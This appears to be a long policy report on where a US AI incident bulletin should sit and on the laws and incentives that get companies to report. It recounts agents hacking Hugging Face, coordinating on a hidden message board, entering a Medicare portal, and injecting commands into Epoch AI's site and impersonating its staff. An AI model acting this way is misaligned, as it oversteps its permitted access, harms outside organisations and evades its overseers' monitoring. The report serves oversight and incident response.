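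CISA can reach far more of the people who would need a warning. In January 2025 it released an AI playbook for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and foreign governments. According to CISA, the playbook explains how partners can voluntarily share AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities, what protections apply to the information they share, and what the agency does after receiving it. CISA has therefore already written down much of an intake process. But the playbook is about cybersecurity, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that recommends a double dose of painkillers.

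The agency has also lost staff and influence. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that CISA was trying to replace staff it had lost. It was also preparing a regulation on reporting cyber incidents, which will make it less neutral as a recipient of information. By the autumn, the White House had left CISA out of public discussions of its new AI task force, and experts warned that this could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). However, an August report called for CISA to be the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centres (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

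### The AI-ISAC and the case against it

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the Department of Homeland Security, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CAISSI's predecessor to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). It would be the first ISAC to serve a technology rather than a sector such as water, finance or healthcare.

The AI information-sharing center was still a draft in February 2026. Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, called it "a pre-decisional memo right now" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were considering several ways to divide leadership between government and industry. By early December, more than 16 months after the plan, there was still no public sign of a launch.

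Andersen had said that the government wanted to get the design right so that industry wouldn't feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group", but parallel groups followed. In July the White House announced that it would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to share software vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that includes NVIDIA, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). The alliance had more than 120 members by then (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026).

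IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own information-sharing centre, thinks the government doesn't need an AI-ISAC. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use. Phishing and customised malware don't have separate ISACs, and part of an ISAC's job is to look at all the threats to its members together. The government already has trusted ways to send sensitive intelligence to the existing centres, so officials could already share any intelligence they have on AI-driven attacks. Those centres discuss AI threats regularly and know how a given threat would affect a bank or a hospital.

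IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in avoiding a competitor. The argument is right about criminals who use AI to write better phishing emails, but it is much weaker for the agent failures of 2026. ISACs are good at describing adversaries, and there was no adversary when a model under test entered Australia's Medicare portal or filed visa applications. A developer with a misbehaving agent also may not belong to the ISAC whose members need the warning. The existing centres would be excellent at delivering notices to their sectors, but they are a poor choice for the single place that receives reports.

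A new ISAC would also need dependable funding. State and local governments have had to handle more of their own cyber defence after changes in federal support for their shared centre, the MS-ISAC, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The Center for Internet Security, which hosts the MS-ISAC, is now testing OpenAI's technology with some of those governments. The pilot may well help them, but a bulletin operator with a similar arrangement would need strict rules for handling reports about OpenAI.

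### Industry bodies and nonprofits

Developers trust each other's engineers more than they trust officials, so an industry body might hear about a problem first. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) adds that developers can brief government informally on a new capability or on early findings from their own testing, on terms that both sides agree. Such arrangements work well for the people inside them, but they leave out the pharmacy chain and the researcher who found the fault. In an industry body, member companies would also decide whether to publish a warning about a member's product.

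The White House may give industry a larger role. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let leading companies form a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such an organisation would be a doubtful host for the bulletin if it also disciplined its members, because they would have a reason to withhold information that could be used against them, as they would with a regulator.

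A nonprofit can accept reports about any company from anyone. This matters to outside researchers, who often report a flaw to only one developer when it affects several, or to nobody. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors for a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass a standard flaw report to every company it concerns. The center would do roughly the intake half of a bulletin's work.

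The difficulties are money and reach. The AI Incident Database describes its accomplishments as real but "far from enough". Some nonprofits that have studied the question want the government to run such a database. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, has joined earlier calls for a national incident database.

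### The Super Intelligence Force's reporting process

The White House has begun to build its own channel. Its Super Intelligence Force has four leaders, including Clayton as chair and Emil Michael of the Department of War as a vice chair. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that the group has no statutory authority. But Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the group's October instruction to report and fix rogue behaviour a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over the companies.

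The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026. That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle advanced AI. Michael's reporting system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems at the labs, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, but discussed no new laws or rules.

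Nearly two months later, the process is still unfinished. At a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Members also discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. This is urgent because the main federal law protecting such sharing expires on 11 December. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) mentions a subcommittee on incident reporting and response, and reports that members discussed possible approaches in November but adopted no rule.

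This channel would be a poor host for the bulletin for two reasons. Its purpose is to warn the government, and the published outline has no step in which the government warns anybody else. It is also very close to officials who can punish companies, which will probably make engineers less willing to report near misses. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against uncooperative companies. Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026) reports that on 3 December the Justice Department said it would investigate and prosecute AI misconduct, though it would not be a "general regulator" of AI.

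Threats may work for breaches, because a company that expects a breach to come out anyway has a strong reason to tell a powerful official first. But nobody outside the company would ever find out about a near miss, and a threat gives the company one more reason to keep quiet about it. Michael's process could still be valuable if it passed what it learned, without the company's name, to a bulletin, and the time to ask for that is before February.

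### How aviation kept the regulator out of the room

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

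The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has expertise in aviation but does not regulate it, to take the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. A contractor does the daily work and the FAA funds it.

A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude sends NASA a report, with a name and phone number on a strip at the top of the form. Analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read it and may call the pilot with questions. They then remove names, dates and other identifying details and return the strip, stamped to prove when the report arrived, after which NASA no longer knows who sent it.

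The stamp is useful because of a limited immunity. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using these reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension provided that four things are true:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unfit to hold the licence;
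- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person reported to NASA within ten days of the event, or of learning of it.

NASA sends alert messages about hazards, such as a confusing chart or a faulty component, to the organizations that can fix them, including the FAA, manufacturers and airports. It cannot order anyone to act. It also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons and a searchable database of reports with identities removed.

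Pilots, controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. This is good evidence that the separation earns trust. The separation's effect on accidents is much harder to establish. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and warning instruments all improved over the same period. The number of reports doesn't measure danger, because reporting is voluntary.

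AI differs from aviation in two ways that make this model harder to copy. First, the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a name may hide very little. Anyone in the industry could guess which company had a thousand agents using a secret message board. Second, the FAA could offer immunity because it had penalties to waive, but no federal agency licenses AI developers, so an AI bulletin would have less to offer in return for candour. Separating the body that receives reports from the one that punishes carries over to AI much better than offering immunity in exchange for reports.

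### The CVE contract scare of April 2025

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, operates the CVE list of software vulnerabilities under a contract with CISA. In a letter that became public on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the programme's board that the contract would run out the next day and that a break in service could harm vulnerability databases, security tools and incident response.

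CISA extended the contract by eleven months just in time. On 16 April, several board members announced a new nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to end the list's dependence on one government sponsor. The European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database in May, although EU law had already required it to. CISA later said the problem had been contract administration, not a lack of money.

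If CISA was right, that is still worrying, because a service that security teams around the world relied on nearly stopped without anyone deciding to stop it. One agency paid for the list, oversaw it and handled the paperwork. Most users learned of the danger from a leaked letter that gave them a day's notice, and no second funder was ready to step in.

Relying on a single funder can still work, as the FAA has paid for NASA's system for half a century. Adding funders causes other problems, particularly if they are software vendors whose flaws appear on the list. Rival lists could also give the same vulnerability different names. For an AI bulletin, a sensible arrangement would include a contract of at least five years, a year's notice before anyone ends it, money from two agencies, and a right for another operator to take over the records and keep the bulletin running.

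### A model division of roles

No single candidate has to do everything. The arrangement that best fits the evidence divides the roles between separate organizations, as aviation does, and protects the bulletin against a funding scare like CVE's.

| Role | Who could do it | What it does | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-setter | NIST, through CAISSI | Defines what to include, the categories and the time limits | See who sent a report |
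| Operator | A nonprofit research centre or an agency that regulates nobody, under contract | Takes in reports, checks them and issues notices | Pass identities to enforcers |
| Advisory board | Developers, deployers, researchers, ISACs, consumer groups | Reviews policy and complaints | Veto a notice |
| Auditor | The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress | Checks speed, secrecy and favouritism | Direct daily work |

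Suppose the company that makes the pharmacies' assistant discovers that the assistant leaks prescriptions. One of the company's engineers calls the bulletin's operator, which confirms the leak and writes a notice. The healthcare ISAC and CISA send the notice to pharmacies and hospitals that afternoon. NIST learns that a leak of this type occurred, but not who reported it. Months later, the auditor compares the time of the call with the time of the notice.

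This is a complex arrangement for a service that may get only a few dozen serious reports in its first year. When a notice goes out late, four organisations can blame each other. A new operator will have fewer people who understand frontier models than CAISSI has, and the best engineers may prefer to work at a laboratory. Companies might also resent reporting the same event to both the bulletin and Michael's office. Starting inside CAISSI, with a written plan to hand intake to a contractor within two years, would be quicker, but the handover might never happen, because agencies seldom give up a function once they have staff and a budget for it.

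The model also leaves out investigation. In aviation a separate board investigates crashes, but AI has no equivalent. GovAI notes that even the EU's reporting regime does not require an independent outside investigation. The operator will feel pressure to fill that gap but should resist, because people talk much more carefully to investigators than to someone who only wants to warn others.

A wrong choice of host would probably show within a year or two, and the symptoms would point to what is wrong:

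- Companies report only what journalists are about to publish, and almost no near misses arrive. Reporters don't trust the host.
- Lawyers write the reports, weeks after the event, and engineers stop answering follow-up questions. The host is too close to enforcement, or people think it is.
- Companies share their serious findings through a private exchange and send the bulletin the leftovers.
- Hospitals and pharmacies learn of problems from the news before the notice reaches them. The host lacks reach, or its approval process is too slow.
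- Notices about the funders' own products are rarer or gentler than notices about everyone else's.
- A report's contents turn up in a prosecution or a leak. In this case the operator should expect reports to dry up within weeks, and a new host may be the only remedy.

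## Getting reports in: duties, incentives and legal protection

Companies will send few reports, even to a trustworthy host, if each report costs them more than they gain. Suppose the company that makes the pharmacies' assistant finds the prescription leak before anyone outside does. To use invented numbers, writing the report and answering questions would cost it $200,000 in staff time. A 5% chance that the report comes out in a lawsuit and adds $20 million to what the company pays is an expected cost of another $1 million. The warning would save other companies $10 million, none of which would go to the company that sent it. Reporting would therefore cost that company an expected $1.2 million, even though the net benefit to everyone together would be $8.8 million.

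Reporting an incident carries legal risk because American courts generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it. A federal rule stops plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove fault, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't discourage repairs. But many courts don't extend the rule to the investigation that led to the repair, and a candid incident report closely resembles such an investigation.

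However, staying silent about an incident saves a company money only if the incident stays secret. In October 2026, an evaluation company called Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers. They tried to inject commands into its database and impersonated its staff by name. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they returned to the real one twice. Both organisations published full accounts on the same day, although no regulator had asked them to. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) attributes this to each side's certainty that the other would publish. A company whose near miss involves no other organisation doesn't face that pressure.

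Three things can make the company more likely to report. Legal protection reduces the risk of reporting, a mandate adds a penalty for not reporting, and reports from outsiders make it less likely that the company can hide a problem by staying silent.

### Voluntary, mandatory and outside reports

Voluntary reporting can start without Congress, and it can cover near misses and poorly understood anomalies that no statute would define well. But nobody can tell whether it is working. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's members have a voluntary sharing agreement, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they had implemented it or how much they used it. A year with few reports under such an agreement could mean that little went wrong or that members weren't reporting.

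Insurers might encourage reporting by charging less to companies that report. They would have a reason to do so, since Wei and Heim list estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident data. Neely points out that insurers paid for ship inspections in the nineteenth century, and for electrical safety testing from 1894, long before governments required either. Such an incentive could take years to develop, and it works only if AI developers buy insurance that covers what their agents do.

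*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit before they join a reporting scheme and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. Developers that withheld reports would then lose money without a regulator having to step in. But somebody would have to judge good faith, and a deposit large enough to matter to OpenAI would keep most small firms out.

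A legal mandate to report depends on the state finding out about unreported incidents. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of its frontier AI law, SB 53, including failure to report. If the state has a 10% chance of learning about an incident the company hid, the expected fine is at most $100,000, far below the $1.2 million that reporting cost in the example above. Embarrassment probably deters large companies more than the fine does. A mandate must also define precisely what companies have to report, and they can lawfully keep quiet about everything else.

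Outsiders have less to lose than developers by reporting incidents. Hugging Face had good reason to disclose the attack on itself, and a customer who got bad dosing advice faces no lawsuit for saying so. But outsiders can't see a developer's logs, and they seldom know which model was responsible. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to take reports from the public as well as from developers. It also protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, which matters because employees may be the only people likely to report a near miss that their company has decided not to report.

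The most developed proposal for combining these channels comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend a mix:

- *mandatory reporting*, in which organisations must report certain incidents, usually to a government agency;
- *voluntary reporting*, in which individuals and groups may report incidents outside the mandate, under clear guidelines;
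- *citizen reporting*, in which the public, journalists and watchdog organisations report what they see.

Dixon and Frase describe a federated framework in which one authority would set minimum requirements and agencies or private bodies would adapt them to their own fields. An independent board would investigate the most serious incidents.

The argument rests on the experience of other sectors that used only one or two of these channels. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. In cybersecurity, the US government has moved from voluntary standards towards mandates. For AI, CSET found only two organisations that actively collected reports from citizens.

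A hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting is the right model for the country, but a bulletin that stays out of enforcement shouldn't run all of it. Regulators should keep the mandatory channel. The bulletin should take voluntary and outside reports, along with whatever regulators can pass on without names.

### What the law requires now

No federal law clearly requires American companies to report that an AI agent has broken out of a test, according to Fischer and Presta. The reporting duties come from states and the European Union.

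| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
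| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, expressly including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, for companies that sign |

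California's 24-hour report goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police, and the 15-day report goes to the Office of Emergency Services. The EU code is voluntary, but companies have a reason to follow it because they can use it to show that they comply with the Act. *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) describes proposed national rules in Australia that could require developers to report such incidents.

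The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois will matter little if hardly any events meet the definition of a reportable incident. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of each.

- *Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.* (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.) Nobody was hurt.
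- *A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.* The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The breach came nowhere near that.
- *A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.* OpenAI did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.
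- *A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring.* This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last category leaves much room for argument. The incident might fit it because the agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But using a hidden channel may not be a "deceptive technique", and the state would also have to show the increased risk of catastrophe. California officials said the incident fell below the threshold, which is a reasonable reading of the wording. The problem is that three of the four categories require a disaster first.

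New York nearly had a broader rule. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a frontier model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, if the episode gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face breach might well have qualified. Later amendments brought the definition close to California's.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is also narrow. It covers only incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Hugging Face attack qualifies. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. If the code's five-day limit applied, it would have run out around 26 July, five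 days after OpenAI identified its models as the cause.

OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The attack received more scrutiny in the EU than in California, even though the EU's reporting duty was doubtful and California's was clear but had a very high threshold. This is partly because EU authorities have stronger powers. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer to check compliance, whether or not a particular event was reportable. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no similar power to investigate.

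### Federal guidance and GovAI's proposals

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has no such threshold. Its last three practices are about telling other people:

- *Practice 8: coordinate with affected parties.*
- *Practice 9: notify government.*
- *Practice 10: share information publicly.*

It makes sense to notify the owner of a system that an agent has entered before notifying officials, because the owner can do more in the first hour. An earlier recommended practice is for companies to set up channels where third parties can report control incidents to them. OpenAI's warning about Medicare went to a general public inbox, so organisations that receive warnings also need a dedicated address for them.

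The NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices, but they are voluntary. They are still the best script available to a bulletin's operator for a first phone call to a company, because they are federal guidance that supports contacting others before an investigation is finished.

GovAI wants state and EU lawmakers to go much further. Its September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations:

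1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute actions to a particular agent.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbours.
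7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The fourth and fifth recommendations may be the most useful to a bulletin. If agents carried a reliable identifier, a victim such as Hugging Face would know at once which developer to call. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. A developer could file on time and then let its system delete the logs, leaving the bulletin's operator with a warning that nobody could check.

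Mandatory near-miss reporting is harder to get right. If the law covers every blocked attempt by every agent, developers will send thousands of reports a week. A law limited to "significant" attempts would need a severity scale, and there isn't one. A voluntary bulletin is a good way to learn what near misses look like before a legislature tries to define them.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("the 2015 Act") offers the strongest existing federal protection for a voluntary report. Schlangen (2026), in *Clarifying Legal Protection for AI Agent Incident Reports*, explains that protection depends largely on what a report describes and which agency receives it first.

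The Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. Indicators include security vulnerabilities, methods of exploiting them or defeating security controls, and the harm an incident causes or could cause. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information it knows isn't directly related to the threat.

A company that sends indicators to the federal government is protected from lawsuits over the sharing only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's process, which CISA operates. One of the few narrow exceptions lets a company discuss an indicator with other agencies after sharing it properly. The October guidance encourages companies to brief NIST and the NSA, but Schlangen notes that it doesn't explain the requirement or the exception. If an engineer calls NIST before submitting the indicator to CISA, the company could therefore lose its protection.

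Applied to the cases in this field, the wording gives uneven results.

| Event | Is it likely to count as a cyber threat indicator? |
|---|---|
| Agents exploit an unknown vulnerability and break into Hugging Face | Yes |
| An agent enters the restricted Medicare portal | Probably, if it got round an access control |
| An agent tries a payroll password and a firewall blocks it | Probably |
| An agent files visa applications on a public website | Doubtful, because anyone can use the form |
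| A chatbot recommends a double dose of painkillers | No |

A court might disagree with some of these readings of the statute. Schlangen wants the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, which write the official guidance on the Act, to add examples involving AI agents so that companies don't have to guess. This would cost almost nothing and require no new law. It would not help with the last two rows, where the problem is the scope of the Act.

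The Act protects companies in three main ways. Nobody can sue a company for sharing an indicator in the way the Act allows. Competitors who share indicators with each other are exempt from antitrust law. Government agencies can't use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action. But the Act does not protect a company from a lawsuit over the breach itself, and a plaintiff can still ask for the logs.

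The Act also protects sharing between private organisations, and only information sent to the federal government has to go through Homeland Security. A developer could therefore send an indicator straight to a bulletin run by a nonprofit without losing its protection from lawsuits. If a federal agency ran the bulletin, submissions would have to go through CISA.

The Act's biggest weakness is that it keeps expiring. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 for about six weeks, until Congress revived it with temporary extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. The latest extension lasts until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without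 new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) counts 35 industry groups in their coalition. If the Act lapses again, information that companies have already shared would stay protected, but new reports would not. An operator should have a second version of its intake instructions ready for 12 December in case the Act lapses.

Renewing the Act won't be enough to bring in reports; companies also need to get something useful in return. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that sharing through CISA's automated system had fallen steeply between 2020 and 2022, even though the Act was fully in force.

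### Newer and weaker shields

The White House has moved from threats towards incentives. At a closed-door meeting in November 2026, the Super Intelligence Force recommended that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for AI companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents. The limits would last 12 months, and agencies could extend them. This account comes from Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website. It cites an administration official, who said that existing standards for regulatory action may be outdated and discourage sharing.

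Even if the account is accurate, a company's lawyer would be unwise to rely on it. A recommendation doesn't bind agencies, and each one would have to say what it won't do. The measure concerns federal regulators, so customers and state attorneys general could still sue. "Critical" incidents may not include near misses. An agency that changes its mind in late 2027 could still have the reports. Before telling reporters that they have any protection, the operator should get written commitments from the agencies most likely to act, starting with the Federal Trade Commission, whose chair attended the meeting.

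The Department of Homeland Security has created ANCHOR-CI, a council where government and critical infrastructure companies can discuss threats, 15 months after dismantling its predecessor, CIPAC. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that CIPAC gave participants liability protections, so executives could discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. The filing that set up ANCHOR-CI omits these protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said companies had counted on them to talk candidly about vulnerabilities.

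The loss of CIPAC's protection affects the bulletin's advisory board more than the reports it receives, because a board of rival developers, hospitals and ISACs would hold the kind of discussion that CIPAC used to protect. Until that protection is replaced, the board should discuss only policy and anonymised cases, and each company should report live incidents separately to the operator.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, is a better model, but its reporting duties start only when CISA publishes the final rule. Organisations in 16 sectors will then have to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agency missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and a target in May 2026. The next target was September,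 and near the end of that month the government had given no update. One security executive estimated that the law would cover about 316,000 organisations.

Under CIRCIA, agencies can't use a submitted report as evidence in an enforcement action, and the public can't obtain it through a records request. The protection does not cover the underlying incident or anything a company hands over under subpoena. A prosecutor must prove what happened from other evidence, such as logs, as if the company had never filed a report. The law therefore keeps companies from being penalised for reporting candidly, but gives them little other protection.

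### Do safe harbours let companies off?

A safe harbour is a legal promise that reporting in good faith will not bring certain penalties. The obvious objection is that the public gets more reports but less accountability. A company that expects to pay for a breach has a reason to prevent one. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the privacy organisation EPIC, makes a version of this case against a Senate bill on telecommunications security, which would limit both the liability of major technology firms and the power of states to act against them. It argues that the worst time to weaken liability is when AI is rapidly uncovering new vulnerabilities.

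That argument is right about broad immunity, and it is a reason to be wary of copying aviation's bargain without its licensing system. It is weaker against a rule like CIRCIA's, which leaves the company liable for everything it did.

It's also unclear how much liability an offer of immunity would remove. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta say that when an AI agent acts by itself, no clearly responsible party can be identified, and companies mostly bear no responsibility for such hacks. The public loses little by giving a developer immunity from a charge that prosecutors probably couldn't prove, but that immunity may not prompt many reports.

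Supporters of safe harbours usually offer three limits, and each has a difficulty.

The first way to limit legal protection is to exclude reckless or deliberate conduct. This keeps the worst companies from escaping penalties, but a company seldom knows on the first day whether a court will call its conduct reckless. If the report can help prove recklessness, a careful lawyer will advise against filing. The exclusion should therefore remove the company's protection from penalties but keep the report inadmissible, so that investigators have to prove recklessness from other evidence.

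A deadline excludes companies that report only when a journalist calls. The deadline should be counted from when the company discovers the problem, as in aviation, and the operator should accept an incomplete first report. A company could respond by looking less carefully for problems, since the deadline doesn't apply until it finds one. Log-keeping rules and outside evaluators help a little.

The third limit preserves victims' claims, but victims can't sue over harm they don't know about. If the assistant leaks a customer's prescriptions and the company tells only the bulletin, the customer may never learn of the leak. Telling the affected people should therefore be a condition of protection, with a short delay if an immediate warning would help an attacker. This is the most important condition, because without it the operator would know about injuries that the victims didn't.

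With those conditions, a safe harbour is worth piloting, as GovAI also recommends. Nobody has shown that one would bring in many more AI reports. A two-year trial with a fixed end date would produce some evidence, whereas permanent immunity would be very hard to revoke.

### One filing for several regimes

Suppose that in February 2027 an agent under test at an American laboratory breaks into a hospital's scheduling system. The laboratory may have reporting duties in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, federal agencies would like a briefing, and other hospitals would need a warning. Healey counted 13 federal cyber forms, which suggests that AI reporting forms could multiply too. One well-prepared report could meet most of these needs.

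| When | What the laboratory does | What this satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | Calls the hospital | Federal practice 8 |
| Same day | Sends technical details through CISA's process, then to the bulletin's operator, NIST and the NSA | The 2015 Act's conditions, if Congress has renewed it; federal practice 9 |
| Within 24 hours | Alerts the police or another suitable authority if lives are at risk | SB 53's urgent deadline |
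| Within 72 hours | Sends a factual core report to each authority whose trigger the event may meet | New York and Illinois; also California's 15 days and the EU code's 5 |
| Every four weeks | Updates the same report until it has resolved the incident | The EU code's interim reports |
| Within 60 days of resolution | Sends a final account | The EU code's final report; material for the bulletin's analysts |

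If the break-in seriously and irreversibly disrupted a hospital that counted as critical infrastructure, the EU code's two-day limit would apply, and the core report should go out on the second day. The hospital may also have to file under CIRCIA once the rule takes effect, and it could attach the laboratory's report to its own.

The core report should contain only what every recipient needs: which system was involved, what it did, when it started and stopped, whom it affected, what the laboratory has done and whom to call. Each authority's extra questions should go in an annex. The laboratory should send the regulators' copies itself, because a bulletin operator that forwards reports to regulators becomes part of enforcement, even if its charter gives it no such role.

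Some of the legal basis for a shared core report already exists. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. A developer can then meet California's duty by following the federal document, even if that document doesn't require a report to California. Emil Michael's reporting process could qualify if its standards were strict enough. CIRCIA will excuse an organisation that has already given substantially similar information to another federal agency, if that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. CIRCIA also calls for a council, chaired by Homeland Security, to harmonise overlapping federal requirements. New York and Illinois could agree to accept the same core report before their laws take effect in January. The EU has no reason to wait for an American form, so it makes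 sense to build the form around the EU code's questions and deadlines.

A company that files a single report for all recipients will write it for the one it fears most. If the Justice Department might read it, nobody will add that an engineer noticed the message board in May and thought it was funny. The core report should therefore leave out causes and blame, and the engineer should have a separate, protected conversation with the bulletin's operator.

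## Turning a report into a notice

Suppose a pharmacy technician emails the bulletin at nine in the morning. A customer typed an odd phrase into the chain's AI assistant, and it listed somebody else's prescriptions. The technician tried the phrase, got the same result and attached a screenshot. The forty other pharmacies that run this assistant should have a warning by the end of the day, and the bulletin's operator has several small decisions to make before then.

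### From the inbox to a warning

Someone on the staff should reply within the hour with a name, a phone number and a reference number, and ask the technician to keep the screenshot but stop testing, since each test exposes another patient. The reply should promise about as much as "We will call you by noon." The usual mistake is to send an automatic receipt and then nothing more, in which case the technician may well post the phrase online to get someone's attention.

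The reference number identifies the report. The operator should give the event its own number too, because several reports may describe one event. Operators make the mistake of waiting until they have checked a report before numbering it, which leaves staff searching for "the pharmacy email" instead of a number. An entry also needs room for other organisations' identifiers. McGregor counted about 23 bodies that work on incident reporting, 19 ISACs and five bodies connected with vulnerability databases, so the same event may soon have several identifiers.

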